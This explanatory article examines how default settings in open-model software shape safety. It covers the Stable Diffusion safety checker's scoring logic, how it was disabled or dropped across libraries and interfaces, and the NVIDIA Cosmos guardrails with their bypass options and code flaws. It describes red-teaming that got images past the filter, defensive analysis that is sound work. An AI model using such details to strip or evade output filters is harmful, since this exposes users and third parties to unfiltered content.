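# How default settings in open-source machine learning libraries affect safety in the products built on them

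## What a default is and how it reaches a deployed product

A default is the value or behaviour that software uses when the person running it specifies nothing. In software for running AI models, some defaults affect safety, such as those that control how randomly a model chooses its words or whether opening a downloaded file can run code on the computer. People who build products on freely available models often leave these settings unchanged, so the safety of their products may depend on choices made by a software library's maintainers or by a stranger who uploaded the model.

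This issue arises mostly with open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) other people can download and run. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls its filters and settings, while a company that offers a closed model on its own servers keeps that control itself. "Open-weight" is also a weaker standard than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. A firm that downloads such a model can change every setting around it, but has to rely on the developer's account of what went into the training.

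### The layers between a model and its user

A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs use. Transformers, maintained by the company Hugging Face, is the best-known library for open models and contains the code that turns a file of parameters into a working model. The parameters are stored in a model repository, a folder of files on a site such as the Hugging Face Hub, the largest public site for sharing models. The folder usually also contains a description of the model's architecture, some recommended settings and a page of documentation. A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, loads the model, keeps it in memory and answers requests, often from many people at once. The application runs on top of the engine and is the only part the end user sees.

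These layers overlap. Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), which announced the library's fifth major version, describes work with popular engines to let them use Transformers as a backend, so that a model becomes available in those engines as soon as somebody adds it to the library. Version 5 also includes its own serving system. Models also convert easily to GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. One model therefore reaches its users by several routes, and the defaults may differ between them.

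Another party in between often repackages the model. In its spring report on the Hub, Hugging Face (2026) reported that models from independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 39% of downloads, up from 17% before 2022, and that many of these developers compress, adapt and redistribute other developers' models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of the company's later mid-year report, Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. Anyone who makes such a conversion can change or drop the settings that came with the original.

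### One request, from the loading of the model to the answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chat assistant for its website on an open-weight model. The first settings take effect when an engineer starts the serving engine, before any customer has typed a word. The engineer gives the engine the name of a repository, and the engine downloads and opens the files. It downloads the current version unless the engineer specifies another. Whoever uploaded the model chose the file format. If it is one of the older formats, which can contain code as well as numbers, the loading library's default determines whether that code may run.

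A customer now asks whether two medicines are safe together. The application's developer may have written a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's text. It might tell the model to refer questions about dosage to a pharmacist. The chat template, a program that comes from the repository, turns the conversation into the exact text format used to train the model. If the developer wrote no system prompt, some models' templates insert a stock one, and other models run without a system prompt. The pharmacy's staff may never have looked at the template.

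The application also sends any sampling parameters its developer set, which control how the engine picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. For the rest, the engine uses the model's recommended values or its own, and which of these takes precedence has changed over time. The engine then generates the answer piece by piece until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit set by the application or the engine. In a plain text deployment, no filter checks the finished answer unless the developer adds one, whereas the standard library for the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a filter already in place.

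The customer controlled only the question. For every other setting, an explicit value from a layer nearer the user normally overrides one from a layer further away. If a layer doesn't set a value, the next layer down determines it. The people who work on the lower layers are further from the product, and none of them know that this one concerns medicines.

### Three things that "safe" can mean here

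The pharmacy's request involves three issues that are best treated separately. The first is the model's output, including whether it gives dangerous advice, draws an image it should not, or refuses a harmless question. Filters, system prompts, chat templates and sampling parameters all affect this. The second is the security of the computer that loads the model, since a malicious file can do damage even if the model never generates any output. PyTorch's file loader and the safetensors format affect this risk. The third is what the deployer learns about the model before using it, which depends largely on the model card, the documentation page in the model's repository.

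None of these guarantees another. A file format that cannot carry code can still hold a model that gives bad medical advice, and a polite chat model can arrive in a file containing code that steals passwords. Bad output harms the customer or a third person, while a malicious file harms the operator. Whether a loader blocks code in a file is nearly a yes-or-no question that an engineer can check, but the effect of a system prompt on a model's answers is a difference in rates that someone has to measure over many prompts.

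### The evidence that people keep defaults

Most of what researchers know about defaults comes from experiments on consumers, patients and employees. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Every dataset compared an opt-out version of a choice, where people got the option unless they declined it, with an opt-in version, where they had to ask for it. Opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, the average increase was about 27 percentage points. An effect of 0.68 is large for the field. The paper cites 0.23 standard deviations for healthy-eating nudges such as smaller plates.

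The results vary widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation, so almost all of it came from real differences between the studies. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) also reports that recent work has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early experiments.

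Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to explain the differences. They found that defaults worked better in consumer purchases and, less certainly, worse in environmental choices. Defaults also worked better where people were likely to read them as a recommendation from whoever set them (endorsement) or as the existing state of affairs (endowment). Surprisingly, the effort of switching away made no detectable difference, but the researchers note that the experiments hardly varied it. Real policies do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. Most of the variation remained unexplained even with all these factors in the model, so someone who sets a default can expect it to matter but has little basis for predicting how much.

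The evidence for programmers is thinner. Reimann and Kniesel-Wünsche (2022), in *Improving the Learnability of Machine Learning APIs by Semi-Automated API Wrapping*, collected 92,402 programs from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and found 41,867 that used scikit-learn, a popular library for conventional machine learning. They counted the values that these programs gave to each of the library's settings. For 2,467 public settings, or 57%, no two programs used different values. One setting of a standard regression model kept its default in all 748 uses, including three in which the programmer wrote the default explicitly. The 57% overstates how often programmers keep the defaults, because it includes settings of functions that no program called. Competition entries that attack the same problem also tend to resemble each other, as Reimann and Kniesel-Wünsche acknowledge. Simon,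 Kolyada and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Hyperparameter Usage and Tuning in Machine Learning Research*, examined 2,000 code repositories attached to published papers, covering scikit-learn, TensorFlow and PyTorch. They found that researchers also left most of the available hyperparameters (the settings that control how a model learns) untouched.

Both of these count how many people kept a value, but neither involved switching the default to see whether behaviour followed, so they are not studies of default effects in the sense of the 2019 meta-analysis. Their counts can't distinguish a programmer who would have picked the same value anyway from one who never noticed the setting. The settings also concern accuracy, speed and debugging, so applying the results to a company deciding whether to keep a content filter requires a further inference.

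### What does not carry over from consumers to programmers

Keeping a default can be a sound technical judgement rather than inertia. *High Per Parameter* (2022) compared 26 machine learning algorithms and concluded that tuning many of them should bring no considerable gain on average, although the defaults do poorly on some datasets. An engineer who leaves such settings alone saves time and, on average, loses little performance.

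A consumer can usually see the choice, such as a ticked or unticked box on a form. But a programmer who calls a function without mentioning a setting does not see it, and may not learn that it exists until something goes wrong. *What Do Developers Ask About ML Libraries?*, a 2019 study of questions on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, describes a scikit-learn user who filed a bug report about inconsistent predictions. One of the library's developers replied that the problem was the tuning.

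Library designers can also supply no default and make the programmer choose. *Adaptoring* (2024) recommends this wherever a setting has no clear most common value. For example, if programmers turn a switch on about as often as off, the library should require them to say which they want. In an organ-donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults*, 82% of people agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when it was not, and 79% when they had to choose. It is an open question whether engineers in a hurry would behave the same way. The rule in *Adaptoring* is also based on how often people use a value rather than how much harm a wrong value could do, which matters more for a safety setting.

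Software defaults matter more than consumer defaults for two other reasons. An employee who stays in a pension plan decides for one person, while the pharmacy's engineer decides for every customer who opens the chat window. A software default can also change after the engineer has accepted it. When a library's maintainers change a default, each product that relied on the old value gets the new one the next time it upgrades the library, possibly without anyone at the company deciding on the change. This can quickly add or remove a protection across many products.

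### How far one default can travel

By December 2025, according to Hugging Face, Transformers was getting more than 3 million installations a day, up from 20,000 a day in the period of version 4, whose first release candidate came out in November 2020. Total installations had passed 1.2 billion. The library covered over 400 model architectures, up from 40, and the Hub held more than 750,000 compatible sets of trained parameters, up from roughly 1,000. Installations overstate the number of users, since automated systems that test software may reinstall a library many times a day, but even a much lower figure would leave a very large number of programs that inherit the maintainers' decisions.

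*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calls the Hugging Face Hub the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. In September 2026 the Hub had more than 18 million users and 3 million models, and over 200,000 companies used it (Huang, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, 2026). In the same announcement, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The purchase is expected to close in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). Nvidia would then own both the most widely used library for open models and the main site for distributing them, although Huang promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder and every make of hardware.

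Downloads from the Hub are concentrated in a small share of models. In its spring report, Hugging Face attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most downloaded models and found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads each. According to mid-year figures in The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads. A setting in a few hundred popular repositories can therefore matter more than the same setting in the other 3 million. It can also remain in use for years, since 13 of the 25 most downloaded models dated from 2022 and none from 2026.

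However, download counts are a poor guide to the reach of any particular default. One of the most downloaded models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. It is a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Because it doesn't generate text, defaults for sampling parameters and system prompts do not apply, but the safety of its file matters on every machine that loads it. Hugging Face also says that automated systems inflate the counts, particularly for small models.

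### Four questions for each case

The eight cases that follow differ a good deal in their technical detail, but the same questions apply to all of them.

A library's maintainers, the model's developer, a serving engine's developers or someone who repackaged the model may have chosen the default, often for reasons unrelated to safety. *An Evolutionary Study of Configuration Design and Implementation in Cloud Systems* (2021) traced 81 changes of default values in cloud software. Developers usually chose values to suit the common use case. For 10 of the 32 numeric settings, they had adjusted the old value to fix a production failure, often without much confidence in the new one.

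A protective default can cause problems for the people who keep it. A filter withholds some harmless images, and a stricter file loader breaks programs that used to work. Such problems give users a reason to turn the protection off and maintainers a reason to remove it.

A single documented option is easier to change than a setting buried in a file that the software downloads automatically. An easily changed default is simpler to correct if it is faulty, but also simpler to remove if it is protective.

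The same study found that developers of cloud software often changed defaults in reaction to reported problems, without systematic assessment. A proper measurement of a safety default would compare the same model or program with the setting on and off, and would also count how many deployments kept the default.

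## The safety checker bundled with Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from written descriptions. CompVis, a research group at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, developed it with the company Runway ML. Another company, Stability AI, supplied computing power and announced the public release in August 2022. The best-known image generators of the time, OpenAI's DALL·E and Midjourney, ran only on their owners' servers. Stable Diffusion's weights were public, so people could run it at home on a single graphics card, where its developers could not control how they used it. The developers therefore included a safety checker, a separate classifier that checks each finished image and blacks it out if it appears to be sexual.

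### A late addition to the code

Stability AI announced a controlled release for researchers on 10 August 2022 and opened the model to everyone 12 days later. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) traced the checker's arrival in the public code to three days before the public release. A staged release is meant to let a small group find faults before the public gets access. These researchers had the model without the filter for most of that period, so the filter was released nearly untested by outsiders.

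*Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI's announcement, described the checker as a classifier "included by default in the overall software package" that would remove outputs that "may not be desired by the model user". On this description, the checker protects users from images they did not want, such as a nude when they asked for a portrait. Stability AI did not promise in the announcement that the checker would prevent users from deliberately making something harmful. The company added that users could readily adjust the checker's parameters, and it asked for suggestions on how to improve it.

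Most programmers encountered the checker in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. Diffusers assembles a model's components into a pipeline, and the pipeline for Stable Diffusion included the checker. A programmer who loaded the model by name therefore got the checker by default. The model's developers intended people to use it with the checker, according to an edit to its documentation titled *Add safety module functionality to readme*.

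The model's weights contain no filter. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis contrasts the Diffusers pipeline, which blacks out some pictures, with the bare model, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. A program that runs the weights outside this pipeline has a filter only if its developers add one.

### How the checker scores an image

The checker relies on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on hundreds of millions of images and their captions. CLIP converts a picture or a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can think of as an arrow pointing somewhere in a space of many dimensions (768 in this case). Training pushed the arrow for a picture and the arrow for its caption towards the same direction, so the phrase "a red bicycle" ends up near pictures of red bicycles. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows agree:

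cos(v, c) = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

Here v is the embedding of the image and c is the embedding of a phrase. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

The developers chose 17 phrases for content they wanted to block, embedded each one with CLIP and stored the resulting vectors, c₁ to c₁₇. Every vector has its own threshold, tᵢ, and the thresholds lie between 0.18 and 0.22. Once Stable Diffusion has finished an image, the checker embeds the image and computes 17 scores:

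sᵢ = cos(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a

If any score is above zero, the checker replaces the whole picture with black. The last term, a, is an adjustment that normally equals zero. Before the checker compares the image with the 17 vectors, it compares it with three others, which stand for depictions of children and which the developers called "special care" concepts. If the image passes the threshold for any of these three, a becomes 0.01, which has the same effect as lowering all 17 thresholds by 0.01. A match with a special-care concept doesn't block an image by itself.

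Suppose, with invented numbers, that a health charity generates a harmless drawing of a doctor listening to a patient's chest. The drawing comes closest to being blocked for its similarity of 0.195 to a concept with a threshold of 0.20. If the patient is an adult, the score is 0.195 − 0.20 + 0 = −0.005, and the drawing is allowed. If the patient is a child, the drawing might also have a similarity of 0.23 to a special-care concept with a threshold of 0.21. Passing that threshold adds 0.01, so the score becomes 0.195 − 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.005, and the checker replaces the drawing with a black rectangle. The developers accepted more mistakes of this kind in order to catch more sexual images of children, although 0.01 is only about 5% of a threshold of around 0.20.

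According to a comment in the code that Boykis reproduces, developers can raise the adjustment to get a stronger filter, though this also blocks more harmless images. But when an image matches a special-care concept, the program sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to the existing value. A developer who had raised the general value to 0.05 would therefore get a weaker filter for images resembling a child than for all other images. This problem does not occur with the default value of zero.

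The checker also returns a yes-or-no flag for each picture. When it flags one, the software prints a message suggesting that the user try again with a different prompt or random seed. The code does not report flagged pictures to anyone or limit the number of attempts. This design is reasonable if the checker is meant to spare users an unpleasant surprise, but it would be strange if the aim were to stop a determined person.

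### Hidden concepts and missing categories

When Rando and colleagues examined the checker in September 2022, it had no model card, so they had to work out its logic from the source code. The code was public, but the developers had published only the embeddings of the phrases that the checker compared images with, not the phrases themselves. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly. They could only guess at the other two, which they later found in a list in a repository belonging to LAION, the nonprofit that assembled the model's training images. Nobody had linked that list to Stable Diffusion, and for unexplained reasons it contained five special-care phrases, while the checker uses three.

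The documentation that followed added little. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists the description, developer, languages and licence only as "More information needed".

All 17 phrases concerned nudity or sex. In the researchers' tests, the checker let violent images through, including violent images of children. The special-care rule could not block these because it only makes the filter stricter about sexual content. The checker also placed no limit on realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited on DALL·E at the time. Stable Diffusion's own model card, which Boykis quotes, listed "egregious violence and gore" and impersonating people without their consent among the misuses of the model, so the developers had many more harms in mind than the filter covered.

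*Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker*, a documentation page for the popular Stable Diffusion interface InvokeAI, prefers the name "NSFW Checker" ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual content) to "safety checker", partly because the tool frequently misses violent and gory images. Someone building a children's story app in 2022 could easily have assumed from the name "safety checker" that it caught those images too.

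The developers told Rando and colleagues that they hid the phrases to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. In the model's documentation, they wrote that hiding the phrases would make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

Rando and colleagues accepted the first reason as valid but thought the drawbacks outweighed it, chiefly because application developers could not judge what the filter missed or add their own protections. It would also have been easy to describe the categories in general terms ("nudity and sex, but not violence") without printing the explicit words. The second reason looks weaker still. The secret lasted less than two months, and the researchers found that users could get sexual images past the filter without knowing the phrases. Computer security has a long-standing principle that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The researchers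 recommend applying it to models, with full documentation, a public list of known failures and a contact for people who discover new ones.

### Harmless images turned black

Rando and colleagues also found a strange pattern in the harmless images that the checker blocked. They generated 15 pictures of one well-known politician in swimwear at a pool. None was explicit, but the checker blocked 8. It blocked none when they put another politician, an actress, an unnamed man or an unnamed woman into the same scene. Pictures of the first politician lie close to the phrase "nsfw" in CLIP's embedding space, and the checker inherited this association because it relies on CLIP's similarities. The developers had not chosen to treat this person differently.

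Fifteen pictures are enough to show that the problem exists but too few to establish how common it is. Even for this one scene, 8 out of 15 is consistent with a true rate from roughly 30% to 75%. The researchers presented the result as a chance finding, not a systematic evaluation.

Other reports of false positives are also scattered. The checker blacked out a picture of dolphins when Boykis was making an illustration for a blog post. In *Weird behavior with StableDiffusionSafetyChecker*, a thread on the forum of the online course fast.ai, a student described training the model on photographs of a toy cat. The checker allowed a picture of the toy riding a bicycle but flagged one of it flying a plane, so the student disabled the checker. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023), an academic study of inappropriate images from the model, rejected the built-in checker for its measurements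 because of its high false positive rate and used two other classifiers instead. This is stronger evidence than the anecdotes, because researchers counting unsafe images had good reason to use the standard tool if it had been accurate enough.

However, complaints about black images probably overstate the checker's errors. In *Lesson 10 official topic*, another fast.ai thread, a student tried two ways of switching the checker off and still got a black picture. After the first attempt the software reported that it had not flagged the image, and after the second it reported no result, so something else in the setup had failed. A user who sees only a black rectangle can't tell whether the checker or another fault caused it, and may turn off a filter that was working properly.

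According to InvokeAI, the checker also took up 1.2 GB of memory on the graphics card, on top of the 3.4 GB that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed. It would not run on cards with less than 6 GB, reduced the size of the pictures that other cards could produce, and added about a second per image. Hobbyists with old graphics cards therefore had a reason to remove the checker even if it never made a mistake and they never wanted sexual pictures.

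### The option to load the model without it

At first, programmers had to edit the library's own files to remove the checker, as the owner of the toy cat did. Version 0.5.1 of Diffusers added a simple option to load the model without it. A contributor who announced the option to fast.ai students in *Lesson 9 official topic* said it was for experimentation and research. The contributor warned that nobody should use it in a production service, a demo or anything else facing the public, and that doing so might breach the model's licence.

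Letting users disable the checker, with a warning, was a sensible compromise in theory. Students and researchers had legitimate reasons to see unfiltered output, and an official option is better than thousands of private edits that break with each update. But the warning relied entirely on readers choosing to follow it. The library cannot detect whether a program that loads the model without a checker is a student's notebook or a public website.

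Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, which it released in November 2022 without a safety checker. Diffusers would normally have displayed a warning that the checker was missing. In *Make sure warning is not displayed for safety checker*, patrickvonplaten (2022), the developer who had merged the checker into the public code in August, edited the new model's files to suppress that warning. The edit had some logic, since nobody had disabled anything and a warning on every start would have been a nuisance. But it also meant that someone who moved from version 1 to version 2 got no notice that the last check on the output was gone.

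Some users still noticed that the checker was missing. Earlier users had asked how to remove the filter, but in *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked how to restore it. The Diffusers pipeline for SDXL, the larger model that Stability AI released in July 2023, also lacked the checker. A reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker* confirmed this and supplied a short program for adding it by hand. Filtering in Diffusers had changed from opt-out to opt-in in under a year.

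The way the software reports results made the loss of the checker in version 2 easier to miss. For each image, version 1 set a field to true or false to show whether the checker had detected sexual content. Version 2 runs in the same pipeline and keeps the field, but without a checker its value is "None", meaning no check took place. A simple Python test of whether the field is true treats "None" like "false", so a website that relied on such a test would keep running after moving from version 1 to version 2 and would accept every unchecked image as clean.

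People who adapted the model could drop the checker too. Many derived models were Stable Diffusion with extra training on a particular style or subject, and whoever uploaded one decided which components to list in its repository. In *Safety Checker*, yekta asked the owner of one such model to restore the checker, which an earlier version had included, so that the model would work with the library's usual settings. yekta pointed out that including it was unlikely to cause problems because people could still deactivate it. The owner invited yekta to contribute the change, and yekta did. This suggests that the checker was sometimes left out through inattention rather than objection, and that one volunteer's request could restore it for everyone who downloaded the model later.

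### Interfaces that left it out and hosts that kept it

Most people who ran Stable Diffusion at home used a graphical interface and never wrote code with Diffusers, so the developers of that interface decided whether to use the filter.

One of the most popular was the web UI by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. Its filter for sexual content was off by default. The developer removed the filter on 10 December 2022, according to a copy of the project's file list in *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), and told anyone who still wanted it to look in the extensions section (*remove NSFW filter and its dependency*). The replacement, *stable diffusion webui nsfw censor*, is a small add-on that replaces flagged images with black squares.

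The removal mattered much less in practice than the title of the change suggests. Users who had never touched the option saw no difference because their filter was already off. The few who had turned it on lost it when they updated and had to install an extension to get it back. The earlier decision to leave the filter off by default had a greater effect. The title also suggests a mundane motive for the removal. The interface required users to install Diffusers because of the filter, and the developer removed both together.

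An earlier version of InvokeAI's documentation describes an installer that asked each user whether the checker should be on by default and saved the answer. That question is close to the forced choice that *Adaptoring* recommends. Later versions put a switch in the settings menu. The documentation also gave users two reasons to turn the checker on: the model would occasionally produce sexual images that nobody had asked for, and running a public server that supplied unfiltered images might be illegal in some places. InvokeAI's version of the checker blurred flagged images and added a warning icon, so users could tell a blocked picture from a malfunction.

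Companies and volunteers who generate pictures for other people on their own machines were more inclined to keep the filter. Replicate, a company that runs models for its customers, explains in *Safety checking* that it keeps the checker on for anyone who generates pictures on its website with SDXL, FLUX (a later model family from another company) or models derived from either. Only customers who call the models from their own programs can turn it off. Replicate gives false positives as the reason, and notes that these customers may prefer another filter. This control also makes them responsible for what their programs show users.

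Other hosts added the checker after running without one. Livepeer, a network that sells video and image processing on its members' hardware, integrated the CompVis checker in May 2024. *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker* (rickstaa, 2024) describes the change, which began as an optional feature and ended with the checker on by default. The AI Horde, a service in which volunteers lend their graphics cards to strangers, temporarily lost its filter when its software was rewritten, so some volunteers kept running the old version. In *nsfw filter is back*, the service's developer announced the filter's return and told these volunteers that they no longer had any reason to stay on the old version.

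Home users have less reason than hosts to keep the filter. At home, the person who puts up with its drawbacks (the memory it uses, the extra second it takes and the occasional harmless picture it blacks out) also decides whether to keep it, and is usually the only one who will see the picture. A host generates pictures for people it doesn't know and may face complaints, bad publicity or prosecution over what they make. The Horde's volunteers had the most direct interest in filtering, since strangers' requests would produce pictures on machines in the volunteers' own homes. The original default was the same for all these users, who then kept or removed the filter according to what they stood to lose.

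### Abuse of the model

The most serious misuse of Stable Diffusion has been making sexual images of children. In June 2023, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff warned in *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, that people were already using open-source image models for this purpose. They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common soon.

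The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, published the first detailed count four months later in *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). Its analysts reported 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. They set aside 9,146 that did not show children or were clearly not criminal, examined the other 11,108, and judged 2,978 of them to be criminal under British law. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of the research, cites more than 20,000 suspected images, about seven times the number the analysts judged criminal.

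The volume has grown since then. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse that the charity assessed in 2025. It also reports 3,443 AI-generated videos, compared with 13 the year before. These totals cover every kind of AI model, and the video count in particular is weak evidence about Stable Diffusion, which makes still images.

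Evidence about the particular model comes mainly from Thorn. Its *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) identifies Stable Diffusion 1.5, which Runway ML released in October 2022, as the most popular base model among offenders. In Thorn's sample of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse, photorealistic AI-generated files made up about 1% of the abuse material shared there. That share stayed roughly stable between June 2023 and a later update, but the proportion of AI images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% to 82.8%.

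### How much of this a filter could have prevented

None of these figures distinguishes images made with the checker removed from images it would have missed. However, the child-protection organisations describe almost entirely other causes.

Thorn traces the model's ability to produce this material to its training data. A model can learn from abuse images directly, or combine what it has learned from adult pornography with what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children. Both risks applied to Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known abuse images in the open dataset used to train it. David Thiel, who led the investigation, told PBS in *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* that such a dataset should have stayed within a research operation,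 if anyone built it at all. A filter on the finished picture determines only whether the user sees it and does not change what the model can produce.

Once a model's weights are public, no one can control what people generate with it. In its 2023 report, the Internet Watch Foundation explained that companies with closed models can restrict both the training data and users' prompts. Both restrictions are less reliable for open models, because anyone can edit the code and train the model further on new images. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the safety checker, which was a separate component from the start. Making it harder to remove from Diffusers would not have helped much, because an offender could have used different software with the same weights.

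According to Thorn, the models that offenders used most were versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that hobbyists and informal groups had trained further on adult pornography. Thorn concluded that even if the original developers had followed best practice in cleaning their data, the effect would have been limited unless those hobbyists had done the same. Thorn acknowledges that this is a counterfactual judgement, and still regards cleaning the data as essential. If cleaner training data would have had a limited effect on these offenders, a filter that users can remove is unlikely to have had a larger one.

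In its 2026 report, the Internet Watch Foundation found that offenders favour open models because these run on their own computers, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. Some of their forums advise against cloud-based services or ban members who use them for this purpose, citing the fear of being identified. A host can keep records and tie a request to an account, while a checker on a private computer only turns the picture black. The AI Horde's developer, for example, restored the filter and also added a system that detects certain combinations of words in a request, logs the request and flags the account and internet address behind it.

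Withdrawing the model has also proved difficult. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from its original page on the Hugging Face Hub in 2024, after two writers on AI policy contacted some of the organisations involved. Hugging Face indicated that it had not removed the model, and Thorn thought Runway ML probably had. Other sites continued to offer it, and nobody could recall the copies people had already downloaded.

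The harms one can reasonably attribute to a missing checker are more ordinary. A pupil using a school's picture generator might ask for a beach scene and get a nude. A small company might update its model and start publishing images that nobody has checked. Someone without the skill or determination to set up a model at home might make sexual pictures of a classmate on a public website that does nothing to prevent it. In each case the user either didn't want the image or wouldn't have gone to much trouble to get it, so a filter that stays on by default can make a difference. There are no good counts of such incidents, because child-protection organisations search for criminal material and a company that discovers its filter was off has little reason to say so publicly.

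## Image and video guardrails after Stable Diffusion: NVIDIA Cosmos, FLUX and filtered training data

Stable Diffusion's safety checker was easy to remove, and developers have since tried other ways to provide the same protection. NVIDIA released its Cosmos video models with a larger set of filters, under a licence that users lost if they disabled the filters. Black Forest Labs, founded by several of Stable Diffusion's creators, supplies filters separately from its FLUX image models and requires users to filter or review the output. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0 so that the model itself would be less able to produce them.

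### The two stages of the Cosmos guardrail

Cosmos models generate physically realistic videos, which companies use to train robots and self-driving cars. A company that builds warehouse robots might generate thousands of clips of boxes falling off shelves instead of filming them. Few of these companies need violent or sexual video, so a strict filter blocks less of what they want than it did for the hobbyists who used Stable Diffusion.

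NVIDIA's page about one of the Cosmos models, *cosmos-transfer2.5-2b*, describes checks before and after the model generates a video. Software first reduces each word in the prompt to its dictionary form, so that "knives" becomes "knife", and rejects the whole prompt if any word is on a list of forbidden words. A keyword list can't recognise a harmful request phrased in innocent words, so a language model called Aegis then checks the prompt for 13 categories of risk, including violence, weapons and suicide. To make Aegis, NVIDIA trained Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, on its own data. If Aegis finds a risk, the user gets an error message and no video.

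Another model then rewrites the prompt in more detail. NVIDIA designed this model to avoid objectionable content, but the company's testers also checked whether the rewriting added unsafe content that the user had not requested.

The second stage examines the finished video. NVIDIA's model card, *Cosmos-1.0-Guardrail* (2025), describes a classifier that converts the frames into embeddings, as Stable Diffusion's checker did with pictures. NVIDIA trained this classifier to distinguish safe frames from unsafe ones, whereas the older checker measured similarity to a short list of phrases. A face detector then pixelates every face larger than 20 by 20 pixels. NVIDIA chose this for robotics and driving, where faces rarely matter, and says it also reduces possible bias by age, gender and race. Pixelation also makes it harder to generate a recognisable video of a real person.

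NVIDIA's red team, which deliberately tries to make a system fail, had tested more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and videos when the company published its account. Trained annotators rated the videos from 1 to 5 in several categories of harm. NVIDIA found that accidents, in which a harmless prompt produces an unsafe video, were the hardest problem to test because there is no fixed method for provoking them. Yet accidents are where a default filter should help most.

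The model card lists "human evaluation" as the performance measure but gives no scores. It warns that the guardrail may classify toxic or indecent content as safe, and gives one example of a prompt that passes (a dog playing with a ball) and one that doesn't (a man wearing only socks). This is much more than the developers of the 2022 checker disclosed, but a company still can't tell from the card how many harmless clips the guardrail would block or how many harmful ones it would let through.

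### What happens when the guardrail is missing

NVIDIA's documentation page *Cosmos Guardrail* states that the guardrail "cannot be disabled". This may be true of the software as supplied, but anyone can edit published code. The licence also forbids disabling the guardrail, which would be unnecessary if nobody could do it.

Diffusers makes the Cosmos guardrail hard to omit by accident. Hugging Face's *Cosmos* documentation lists the safety checker as an optional pipeline component with a default of "None". For Stable Diffusion 2, "None" meant that no check took place, but a Cosmos pipeline that receives "None" creates the standard checker itself. If the checker's files fail to load, the pipeline doesn't start, which engineers call failing closed. A programmer who forgets about the checker therefore gets either filtered video or an error message. The disadvantage is that a fault in the filter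 can stop an application that would otherwise work.

Cosmos 3, which NVIDIA released in May 2026, gives programmers more control. The change that added it to Diffusers included the guardrail and an option to turn it on or off for each generation. The sample programs in the model's documentation, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), explicitly turn the guardrail on. Programmers often start by copying an example, so the samples can act as a second default.

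The image and video extension of the serving engine vLLM also turns on the Cosmos 3 guardrail by default. The operator can switch it off for the whole server, and individual requests can skip it. If a company lets customers send requests straight to the engine, those customers can skip the guardrail unless the company blocks that option. If the guardrail is on but its software is missing, the engine stops with an error.

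The error message warns of a violation of the NVIDIA Open Model License, although Cosmos 3 has a different licence. Someone probably copied the message from code for earlier models.

vLLM's default is also weaker than the two-stage system that NVIDIA describes for earlier models. It checks prompts with a keyword list and a language model, but the only check it applies to the finished video is face blurring. The classifier for unsafe frames is off. The code also has a flaw that appears only if somebody enables this classifier. When the classifier rejects a video, the engine returns the original frames, without even the blurring. A comment in the code explains that this should not happen in practice because the classifier is normally off. An operator who enabled it for extra protection would thus get none from it, and might not notice without testing a video that the classifier ought to block.

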